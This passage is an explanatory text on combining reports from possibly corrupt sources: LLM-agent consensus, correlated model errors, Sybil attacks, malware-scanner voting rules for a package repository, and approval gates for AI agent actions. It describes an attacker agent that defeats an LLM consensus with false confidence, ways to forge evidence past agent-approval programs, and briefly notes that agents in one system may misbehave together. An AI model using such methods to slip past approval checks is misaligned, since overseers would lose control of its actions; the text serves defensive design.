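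Discarding messages could cut some agents off from good answers, so Lee and colleagues also set a condition on how the agents are connected. For any two groups of agents with no shared members, at least one group must contain an agent with at least F + 1 neighbours outside its group. After that agent discards F messages, it still hears from at least one outsider, so the network can't split into groups that ignore each other.

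This condition again gives the limit of one half. If we divide seven agents into groups of three and four, no agent can have more than four neighbours outside its group, even if every agent is connected to every other. F + 1 is therefore at most four, so F is at most three.

Lee and colleagues used seven agents: four strong models, two weaker ones and one attacker that always reported a confidence of 1.0. They tested three ways of connecting the agents, and the ranges in the table cover all three.

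| Task | CP-WBFT: group right | Self-Anchored Consensus: group right | Each strong agent right before discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mathematics problems | 35–43% | 79–80% | 77–81% |
| 30 commonsense questions | 17–27% | 73–83% | 83–85% |

One attacker was enough to ruin CP-WBFT, while the alternative kept most of the strong agents' accuracy. But the group did no better than one of its strong models working alone, even though the discussion took more computation. The weaker agents did improve on the mathematics problems, from about 24% right to about 33%.

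The attack also exploited a weakness that only CP-WBFT has, because false claims of confidence don't affect agents that ignore them. An attacker who knew about Self-Anchored Consensus would instead write a false answer that was convincing to the other models. The proof guarantees only that the receiving agent's own model scores each answer the agent keeps at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. A false answer can therefore pass if that model gives it a high enough score.

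### A guarantee against every possible report

An experiment can test a decision rule against only a few of the lies that attackers might tell. Wang, Muller and Sun instead judge a rule by its guaranteed probability of reaching a correct decision, whatever the attackers report.

For example, suppose a panel has five sources, each honest with a probability of 80%, independently of the others, and honest sources always give the right yes-or-no answer. Attackers do the most damage to a majority vote by all giving the wrong answer. Even then, the vote is right if at least three sources are honest, so it is guaranteed to be right at least 94% of the time, whatever the attackers do.

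Honest sources can also make mistakes. If each honest source is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, a source has at least a 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% chance of giving the right answer, and the guarantee for the vote falls to 86%.

Weights help when some sources are more likely to be honest than others. Suppose again that honest sources are always right, and that one source is honest with a probability of 95% and the other four with 70% each. A simple majority guarantees a correct decision 90.3% of the time, which is worse than trusting the best source alone (95.0%). Weighting each source by its log-odds of honesty gives the best source a weight of 2.94 and each of the others 0.85. The best source is then outvoted only if all four others disagree with it, and the weighted vote guarantees a correct decision 95.4% of the time.

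If yes and no are equally likely, no rule can guarantee more in this example than the log-odds vote. The attackers could always give the wrong answer, and each source would then be an independent voter that is right exactly when it is honest. The log-odds vote is the best rule for such voters, and no other attack harms it more.

This use of the weights is safer than basing them on past accuracy, but it requires the probability that each source is honest, which is harder to find. A record of 1,000 right answers shows that a scanner is capable but not that it is honest, because a scanner controlled by an attacker waiting for a valuable target would have the same record. The probability has to come from other evidence, such as who runs the scanner and how difficult it would be to break into. The calculation also assumes that sources become corrupt independently. If all five sources in the first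 panel are honest together or corrupt together, the guarantee falls from 94% to 80%, the same as for a single source.

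## When sources fail together or are not who they seem

Every guarantee so far assumes at most f corrupted sources, and designers often choose f by assuming that sources fail independently. Suppose each of five scanners gives the wrong result on about 5% of updates. If their mistakes are independent, three or more will be wrong on the same update about 0.1% of the time. If all five are copies of one program, they make the same mistakes, so a majority vote is wrong about 5% of the time, the same as a single scanner.

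Even a small overlap in the scanners' errors makes the vote much less reliable. Suppose a tenth of each scanner's errors come from a bug in a library that all five use to unpack files. The bug alone makes the vote fail on 0.5% of updates, and the total failure rate is about 0.6%, five times the rate for independent scanners. Adding more scanners that use the same library can't bring the rate below 0.5%.

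This is a common-mode failure, in which several supposedly separate sources go wrong together for the same reason. Suppose the repository uses MAX, blocking an update if any of the five scanners flags it, and each scanner misses 5% of harmful updates and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If the scanners are independent, all five miss a harmful update about three times in ten million, but at least one of them flags 23% of harmless updates. If they are five copies of one scanner, both figures are 5%. Shared errors therefore reduce false alarms but remove the main advantage of MAX, which is that only one source has to detect the harm. Errors can also be shared across dimensions. If one language model gives all seven scores, a disguise that fools it may lower all seven.

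### Two frozen sensors

On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 operated by XL Airways Germany crashed into the sea near Perpignan, France, during a check flight at the end of a lease. All seven people on board died. The aircraft had three sensors for its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift.

Technicians rinsed an Airbus A320 without properly protecting its angle-of-attack sensors, and water got into two of them and froze at altitude, according to AINonline's summary of the official investigation by the French bureau BEA, *Accident A320 Crew Did Not Notice Jammed AOA Probes* (2010). *XL AIRWAYS Germany*, an account of the accident, says both sensors stopped moving in level flight at about 32,000 feet and stayed in the same position until the end of the flight. *A320, vicinity Perpignan France, 2008* says the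 blockage disabled the aircraft's normal angle-of-attack protection.

With three sensors, two working ones can outvote a faulty one, but here a single rinse had disabled two. Because both froze during the same level flight, their readings would have been similar, and at first roughly correct. Once the aircraft slowed down and its true angle of attack rose, the working sensor would have disagreed with the other two. Taking the median, or using any rule that favors the two readings that agree, would then have given a value based on the frozen sensors.

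The sensors contributed, but the BEA mainly blamed the pilots' improvised test procedures, which left them too busy to notice the problem. The Flight Safety Foundation notes that the pilots were also doing the low-speed checks at a relatively low altitude.

### Programs written separately

The frozen sensors had gone through the same rinse, but sources can also fail together without a shared accident. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system takes a majority vote on their outputs. The idea dates from 1978, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports new experiments with it now that language models have made programs easy to produce.

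In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program that read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already gone through several million tests.

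Each program was very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of cases. At these rates, if failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 cases. They did so on 1,255, including two on which eight programs failed at once.

Voting still helped. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* gives an average failure rate of about 700 cases per million for one program and 40 per million for a vote among three. But if the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on only about one case per million. Anyone who assumed independence would have underestimated the vote's failure rate more than thirtyfold.

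About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs, and every shared fault that Knight and Leveson had analysed appeared in programs from both universities. For example, more than one student forgot one of the two ways in which three points can form a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people who never talk to each other still make mistakes in the same places.

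The result started a long dispute with Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students. As Knight and Leveson quote them, the critics argued that the programs came from a casual classroom exercise on a small problem with too little testing. In their own experiment with six programs, only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that a vote fails when programs fail on the same input, even if their faults are different, and that the critics hadn't reported how often this happened. A later NASA study of 20 programs also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently.

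The reply seems convincing on this point, but its claim is narrow. Knight and Leveson said only that nobody should calculate the reliability of N-version programming by assuming that the versions fail independently, and never that the technique doesn't work.

Testing can't show whether failures are independent in the most critical systems. Knight and Leveson describe a standard for airliners under which a critical system may fail at most about once in a billion hours, or 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that no experiment can justify assuming independence at that level of reliability.

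### Language models that make the same mistakes

Language models often learn from much of the same text, so they may pick up the same misconceptions and even the same poisoned documents. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

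Random guessing is a low standard for comparison, because some wrong answers tempt everyone. But Kim and colleagues also found that models from the same company shared more errors, and that more accurate models did too, even when they had different developers and designs. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

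Other tasks give similar results. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed on the same legal question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote got only 84.3% right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

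A formula from survey statistics turns such correlations into an effective number of votes. If n votes each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, their average has variance σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n. That equals the variance of an average of

n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent votes. As n grows, n_eff approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it.

Kohli (2026) applied this to nine models from seven families in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar models could never raise that above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

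Some of these sentences were ambiguous, and a model that disagrees with a divided public isn't clearly wrong, but the nine votes were worth only 2.7 even where at least 80% of people agreed. The panel was 72% accurate, and Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached 94%. Across four datasets, weighting the judges by accuracy, or using a standard method that infers their error rates from their votes, closed at most 11% of this gap.

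Choosing models from different companies isn't enough to make their errors independent. The most strongly correlated pair in Kohli's panel was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, also found correlated errors among newer models that had to choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The table compares several panels on the same 400 pairs of answers.

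| Panel | Average accuracy of a judge | Correlation of errors | Effective votes | Majority vote's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| The same three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Adding the small models to the six large ones doubled the effective number of votes and slightly improved the majority vote, even though each small model was much less accurate. But three strong models with highly correlated errors still did best. Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number of votes measures independent information and doesn't predict accuracy.

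Agents in one system may also misbehave together, since they may run on the same model and can influence one another through their messages.

### One party with many names

An adversary can also invent sources, for example by opening a hundred reviewer accounts. This is called a Sybil attack. John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) showed that open networks can't reliably prevent it without a trusted authority that issues identities or a resource requirement that limits how many each party can create.

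Participants in a network see only one another's messages, so one computer can pose as many participants by sending messages under different names. The network could require each newcomer to solve a puzzle that takes a lot of computing. But the puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, so an attacker with a hundred times that participant's computing power can pass as a hundred participants. Everyone also has to solve their puzzles at the same time, or the attacker can solve them one after another under different names. Asking existing members to vouch for newcomers fails once the attacker controls enough of those members.

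Suppose ten honest scanners each score harmful updates 0.9 and harmless ones 0.1, and the repository blocks updates at 0.5. The attacker adds fake scanners that report 0 or 1.

| Rule | Fakes needed to hide the harmful update | Fakes needed to block the harmless one |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 9 | 8 |
| Median | 10 | 10 |
| MAX | No number is enough | 1 |

Fake scanners can lower a mean by diluting it, or a median by outnumbering the honest scanners, but they can't lower the highest honest score. If strangers can join freely, MAX is therefore the only one of these rules whose alarm they can't suppress, but it is also the easiest for them to trigger. Agreement protocols are more fragile than the mean or the median. They need at least 3f + 1 participants to tolerate f fake ones, so ten honest participants can tolerate four fakes but not five, which would require 16 participants in total instead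 of 15.

Sybil attacks are common where identities are easy to create. On the blockchains that Xiong and colleagues studied, 59% to 91% of the reviewers who rated AI agents showed signs of coordinated Sybil behaviour.

**Verified identity** is the most direct remedy. An authority checks each participant's passport or company registration and issues one credential. Everyone has to trust that authority to be honest and hard to deceive, and honest people who need anonymity may stay away. A thief can still take over a real person's account. Verified sources also aren't necessarily independent, since ten registered companies might all resell the same model.

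**A stake** is a deposit that a participant loses for lying. If each of 100 honest scanners has deposited $1,000, an attacker needs $101,000 to outvote them. This works only if the attack is worth less than that to him or he can't raise the money. Taking the deposit also requires proof that the scanner lied, which is hard to get when it reports a harm score of 0.4 instead of 0.6. If the system instead punishes whoever disagrees with the majority, it will punish the one scanner that detects what the others miss.

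**Limits per origin** count all reports from one company, payment account or block of internet addresses as a single vote. A thousand fake accounts from three origins then have three votes. The method relies on new origins being expensive, but attackers can rent addresses or use hacked computers in many places. The limits also take votes away from honest people who share an origin, such as people at the same university.

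**Random sampling** picks a small panel from a large pool, so that an attacker can't know in advance whom to corrupt. If 20% of a large pool is false, a panel of five has a false majority 5.8% of the time and a panel of 25 only 0.04%. But if fake identities make up 60% of the pool, those figures rise to 68% and 85%, and enlarging the panel makes a false majority more likely. Sampling needs an honest majority in the pool and a random choice that the attacker can't predict or influence.

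### Estimating shared failures before an attack

None of these remedies helps when honest sources share a weakness. The usual defence is diversity, which means using sources that differ in ways that matter for the likely failures. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers deliberately look for causes that could disable several parts at once, then change the design to remove those causes.

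The repository could list what each scanner depends on, such as its model, training data, software libraries and the company that runs it. If three of the five scanners use the same model, a single trick could fool all three and decide the majority vote. Combining those three into one vote leaves three votes in total, only one of which the trick could change. But the repository would then lose whatever the three scanners would have found separately.

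A list can miss hidden connections, so the repository should also measure how often scanners fail together:

1. Run every scanner on the same set of updates whose true status is known.
2. Record which scanners were wrong about each update.
3. Calculate the correlation between the errors of each pair, and the effective number of votes.
4. Check whether particular groups of scanners fail together, since an average correlation can hide this.

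Each update should count as one observation, however many scanners judge it. Hossain and colleagues compared two sets of answers using 100 examples and ten judges. On one type of question, they found a statistically significant difference in 79% of trials when they treated all 1,000 votes as independent, but in 52% when they counted each example once.

A few hundred examples may be enough to estimate the correlations. In Kohli's tests, the effective number of votes settled after about 200. Rare joint failures are much harder to measure. If a majority never fails in 100 examples, the true failure rate could still be almost 3%.

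These estimates apply to ordinary inputs, but an attacker chooses his own. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, a vote among three programs failed on about 40 random cases in a million, so an ordinary user would rarely hit one. An attacker who finds one of those cases can submit it every time. A scanner he controls can also give correct results while the estimates are being made, and a library that has never failed may contain a flaw that only he knows about.

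Hossain and colleagues found that when errors were concentrated in a small group of judges, the average correlation could fall while majority decisions became less reliable. If the repository gives less weight to scanners with similar errors, an attacker could have his fake scanners disagree on unimportant updates to seem independent. He could also have one of them copy an honest scanner's mistakes, so that the honest scanner loses weight as a duplicate.

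To reduce this risk, the repository could include deliberate attacks among its test updates and repeat the measurements with new attacks. This shows how the scanners fail together under attacks the testers thought of, but an attack they didn't anticipate could still produce a different pattern.

If the repository can't trust any estimate of the correlations, the safest choice in simple yes-or-no problems is to use only the best source. De Oliveira and colleagues proved this for honest sources. They also show that with two possible states of the world and k possible actions, the safest policy never needs more than k − 1 sources, however many are available. In several of the language-model tests above, the best single model did beat the panel, but identifying that model required known answers.

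## Putting the parts together in one decision rule

For the package repository, a median suits the five repeated scores on each aspect, and MAX suits the seven different aspects. A rule that combines them has four steps:

1. Take the median of the five scanners' scores on each aspect.
2. Take the highest of the seven medians.
3. If this is below 0.5, publish the update. Otherwise hold it, so that nobody can install it for now.
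4. Remove a held update permanently only after a person, or a second group of reviewers, has confirmed the harm.

This rule holds back the password stealer, whose median for network behaviour is 0.9. It publishes the harmless update despite one false 1.0 for provenance, because the median for provenance stays at 0.1.

### How many false scores the rule withstands

Two false scores on every aspect can't change the decision if the other three scanners agree about which side of 0.5 each aspect belongs on. Three false scores on a single aspect, or 8.6% of all the reports, can force an alarm or hide harm that shows only on that aspect. Harm that shows on several aspects is harder to hide because the attacker needs three false scores on each one.

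Random corruption does much less damage. If each report independently has a 5% chance of being corrupted, three or more of the five scores on a given aspect are corrupted about 0.12% of the time. The table shows how often corrupted reports could force an alarm on a harmless update under this rule and three others.

| Rule | Corrupted reports can force an alarm |
|---|---|
| Highest of all 35 scores | 83% |
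| One scanner per aspect, then the highest of the seven scores | 30% |
| Each scanner's highest score, then the median of those five | 17% |
| Median for each aspect, then the highest of the seven medians | 0.8% |

The last two rules apply the same two steps in a different order. If the rule takes each scanner's highest score and then the median of those scores, three false scores can force an alarm even when each is on a different aspect. If it takes the median for each aspect first and then the highest median, all three false scores have to be on the same aspect. Medians can also discard a true warning from the only scanner that runs the code, so the repository could make run-time behaviour a separate aspect and have several scanners run the code.

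These percentages assume that each report is corrupted independently. In the repository, the same five scanners cover all seven aspects, so an attacker who takes over three of them controls every median. If each scanner independently has a 5% chance of being compromised, the attacker gets at least three 0.12% of the time. For harm that shows on one aspect, the risk is the same as before. For harm that shows on three aspects, independently corrupted reports would hide all three only about once in 600 million cases. Compromised scanners would still hide all three 0.12% of the time. Any weakness the scanners share raises the risk further.

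Attackers do target security scanners. In March 2026, someone published two versions of LiteLLM, a popular library for using language models, that stole login credentials. The *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the main public store of Python code, traces the attack to an access token exposed through Trivy, which Red Sky Alliance's *LiteLLM PYTHON* identifies as a security scanner. The attackers used Trivy to steal the token, not to falsify a score, but a scanner with that kind of access is worth attacking for either purpose.

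### Choosing a rule by its costs

The median requires three of the five scanners to give an aspect a high score. The repository could instead require two, or only one, which amounts to MAX over all the scores. The best choice depends on how costly each kind of error is. If a share π of updates is harmful, the expected cost per update is

π × m × C_M + (1 − π) × a × C_F,

where m is the share of harmful updates that the rule misses, a is the share of harmless ones that it blocks, and C_M and C_F are the costs of a missed alarm and a false alarm.

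We can take realistic numbers of updates from PyPI. In *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches*, Vu, Newman and Meyers (2022) report that PyPI gets about 20,000 new releases a week and that administrators remove about 20 malicious packages a week. Suppose that each scanner gives a false alarm on 2% of harmless aspects and detects 90% of harmful ones, that the scanners' errors are independent, and that harm shows on only one aspect.

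| Scanners that must agree on an aspect | False alarms | Harmful updates missed | Cheapest if one miss costs as much as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (median) | 11 a week | One in six weeks | 7 to 3,200 false alarms |
| 2 | 531 a week | One in two years | 3,200 to 1.1 million false alarms |
| 1 (MAX) | 10,128 a week | One in about a century | More than 1.1 million false alarms |

Requiring two scanners instead of three adds 520 false alarms a week and prevents 0.162 misses, so it is worth doing only if a miss is more than 520/0.162, or about 3,200, times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss were less than seven times as bad, it would be better to require four scanners. Requiring high medians on two different aspects would be a bad choice here, because the repository would miss nearly all of the 20 harmful updates.

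If a false alarm costs $50 of people's time, 3,200 of them cost $160,000. A password stealer in a very popular package could easily do more damage. But the administrators whom Vu and colleagues interviewed said many malicious packages have almost no downloads. The repository could therefore raise an alarm when two scanners flag a popular package, and require three for the rest. An attacker could then force an alarm on a popular package by corrupting two scanners, but would need to corrupt four to hide malicious code in it.

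Real scanners were much worse than those in the table, at least in 2022. Vu and colleagues measured false-alarm rates of 15% to 97% in the tools they tested, and some tools gave more alerts for harmless packages than for malicious ones. The administrators considered even a 0.01% rate too high, which would mean about two false alarms a week. They were willing to spend about 20 minutes a week on malware reports, at roughly a minute per alert, so the 20 real cases already took up all of that time. With the rates in the table, the median would require about half an hour a week, two scanners more than nine hours, and MAX about 170 hours.

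PyPI has more capacity now. PyPI (2025) says it handled more than 2,000 malware reports in a year, 66% of them within four hours and 92% within a day.

### Holding an update before removing it

The harm from a false alarm depends on whether the repository can undo its response. PyPI's administrators used to respond to malware mainly by deleting the whole project, which was almost irreversible. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) describes an alternative: nobody can install or change a suspect project, but an administrator can restore it. Administrators quarantined about 140 projects between August and December 2024. They restored only one, after its owner removed deliberately unreadable code that broke the site's rules, and deleted the others.

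Lonkar gives a condition for when human review is worth its cost. Suppose an automatic decision is right with probability q, a wrong one costs L, a review costs c, and reviewers still get a share r of cases wrong. Deciding automatically costs (1 − q)L on average, and reviewing costs c + rL, so review is cheaper when

q < 1 − r − c/L.

With the median rule, about 20 of the 31 weekly alarms are real, so q is about 0.65. If the repository would do up to 100 reviews to prevent one wrongful removal, and reviewers are wrong 5% of the time, review is worthwhile whenever q is below 0.94. The repository should therefore have someone check these alarms before it removes anything.

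Reviewers can also repeat a machine's mistake. npm, the main registry of JavaScript code, once wrongly flagged a user as a spammer. Its staff then removed the account with a tool they had used thousands of times in the preceding months. Reviewers may be less likely to approve a removal out of habit if they have to examine the code before seeing the scanners' verdict.

A second quorum can replace a single reviewer. PyPI considered quarantining a project automatically after reports from two approved security researchers, or from one approved researcher and one other user. At most one report from an ordinary user counts, so a thousand fake accounts have no more influence than one. A dishonest researcher with a spare account could still quarantine any project, which may be acceptable for a temporary hold. For permanent removal, the repository should require f + 1 approved reviewers to agree,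 where f is the number who might be dishonest, so that at least one honest reviewer has confirmed the harm.

### When blocking does harm

Blocking can itself cause harm. Checkmarx's *When Vigilance Causes an Outage* describes how npm removed Stylus, a legitimate package, in July 2025 after it was mistakenly labelled as malware. Software that depended on Stylus could no longer be built from npm. Checkmarx couldn't tell whether a person or an automated system had made the decision.

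When a new version of an established package looks suspicious, the repository can hold that version and keep offering the previous one. PyPI's original quarantine covered whole projects, because most malware reports concern projects that are malicious from the start. PyPI accepted that quarantining a mature project would also cut off users of its older, safe versions. According to Red Sky Alliance, the two malicious LiteLLM versions were available for about three hours before PyPI quarantined the project. PyPI lifted the quarantine later that day, after those versions had been withdrawn.

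Offering the previous version is a poor default if the held update fixes a security flaw, because users keep the flaw while they wait, which a saboteur might want. The repository should review such updates first and set a deadline for a decision. It shouldn't publish them automatically when the deadline passes, because a thief could then label his password stealer a security fix and wait.

The repository also needs a rule for scanners that give no answer. Suppose a harmful update gets two honest scores of 0.9 and two false zeros, and the attacker has crashed the fifth scanner with a malformed file. The median of the four remaining scores is 0.45, so the update goes through. A safer version of the rule has three outcomes:

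- **Hold as harmful** if at least three scanners give any aspect 0.5 or more.
- **Publish** if at least three scanners give every aspect less than 0.5.
- **Escalate to a person** in all other cases.

The attacker's update now goes to a person, because only two scanners gave it a low score. But abstentions can use up a lot of reviewers' time. If each score is independently missing 5% of the time, about 0.8% of harmless updates will have an aspect with too few scores. That is about 160 updates a week, so the repository should rerun the missing scans before sending these updates to reviewers.

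### Flooding the reviewers

An attacker who can't get past the rule can try to make people stop following it. *Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008) describes alert flooding, in which an attacker sets off so many alarms that the operator can't deal with them. Many security teams already get too many alarms without an attack. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) cites an estimate that a typical company's security centre may receive over 17,000 alerts a week, more than half of them false.

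Taking the median score stops one corrupted scanner from flooding the repository with false alarms, but an attacker can also upload hundreds of harmless packages that look malicious. Even scanners that work correctly would give these packages high scores, so no way of combining the scores would help.

Suppose reviewers can check 60 alarms a week and usually get 31. If an attacker uploads 600 suspicious packages, reviewers can check less than a tenth of that week's alarms. If the repository publishes the packages they don't reach, a password stealer among the 600 has about a 90% chance of getting through. If it holds them instead, the password stealer stays out, but honest maintainers may have to wait months for their held updates, because the backlog would take about 20 weeks to clear with 31 ordinary alarms still arriving every week.

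PyPI has faced something similar. ITPro's *PyPI attack* reports that it once suspended registration of new users and projects because malicious ones were arriving faster than administrators could respond. This kept out honest newcomers as well as attackers. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that during the LiteLLM attack, hundreds of bots posted spam in the public discussion to bury people's warnings to one another.

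Hiring more reviewers is a weak defence, because an attacker can create alerts with much less effort than people need to check them. *Adaptive Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2013) proposes that the system detect a flood and then send fewer alerts, even if it has to drop some. This protects the operator, but the alert for the real attack could be among those dropped. *Strategic Alert Throttling* tries to keep alerts that fit together as steps of a known kind of attack. *RADAMS* (2021) chooses which alerts to show according to how much attention a person has available. The repository could take a simpler approach by limiting the review time any one origin can use and giving established packages a separate queue. A flood from new accounts would then mostly delay other new accounts.

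People may also respond to constant false alarms by loosening the rule or switching it off. PyPI began a trial of automated malware checks in 2020, and administrators disabled them two years later. Quadri's KYA makes loosening harder by letting each customer change the default risk weights only to make them stricter, but tired reviewers could still approve everything without reading it.

### Approval rules for AI agents

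Designers of systems that approve the actions of AI agents have reached similar rules. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes a program that checks each action an agent proposes, such as installing new software on a company's servers. The program decides by taking the MAX on a scale with three levels: allow the action, send it to a person, or deny it. If any matching rule denies the action, the program denies it, regardless of the other rules. Otherwise, it sends the action to a person if a rule calls for review, if required evidence is missing, or if no rule covers the action.

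The program requires particular types of evidence. If an action needs an approved change request, ten other documents can't replace it, so an agent gains nothing by supplying evidence in bulk. But one accepted document of each required type is enough, so a single convincing forgery can satisfy a requirement, whereas the repository's median would fail only if three scanners were fooled. To catch forgeries, VeriWeave relies on checking each document's source, date and signature, and on looking for contradictions.

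Mohsenzadegan and colleagues tested the program on 60,000 artificial cases. It was right 98.9% of the time and never allowed an action it should have denied or sent to review. When they removed the evidence requirements, 57% of attacks succeeded. When they removed the priority given to denials, the program wrongly allowed 21% of all cases. But they generated the correct answers from the same kind of rules the program enforces, so a high score is unsurprising.

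A smaller test used 150 invented cases based on EU and Austrian law, which two people labelled independently. VeriWeave agreed with them on 80%. Its 30 errors were all actions that it sent to review but both people would have allowed. These made up more than a third of the actions they would have allowed. Gemma 4 31B, a language model, agreed with them on 97% and, like VeriWeave, allowed nothing that it shouldn't have. Only 70 of the 150 cases were actions that VeriWeave should not have allowed, so its true error rate on such cases could still be up to about 4%. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues warn that too many reviews may lead teams to bypass the program or approve actions mechanically. They suggest first running it without letting it block anything, to see how many reviews it would create. All these results come from the program's designers, and none of the tests covers an attacker who has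 taken over the program itself or the systems it trusts.

*From Proposal to Verified Effect* (Creadore, 2026) presents Praxa, which allows an action only if seven conditions all hold, including conditions on the user's identity, their consent and the available budget. If each check independently rejected 1% of legitimate actions, Praxa would block about 7% of them. Praxa also protects a few dimensions when it compares two versions of an agent, so better accuracy or speed can't make up for a new version breaking an authorization or safety rule. It can use a weighted score to summarise the results, but not to approve the new version.

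Praxa also treats an action as uncertain until a separate check confirms its effect. If a payment request times out, for example, the system can't record it as a success or a failure until it has checked whether the money moved.

The evidence for Praxa is weaker than for VeriWeave. Creadore reports that the software passed more than 1,000 of his own tests, which show only that the code behaves as he intended. In a small trial on 12 computing tasks, the agent succeeded in 17 of 36 attempts both with and without an added layer for planning, checking and recovering from errors, but it used 37% more input text and 51% more output text with the layer. That trial didn't test whether the approval rule stops attacks. Creadore has designed a study of forged permissions, false confirmations and similar attacks, but he hasn't run it yet and doesn't claim that the system is secure against them.
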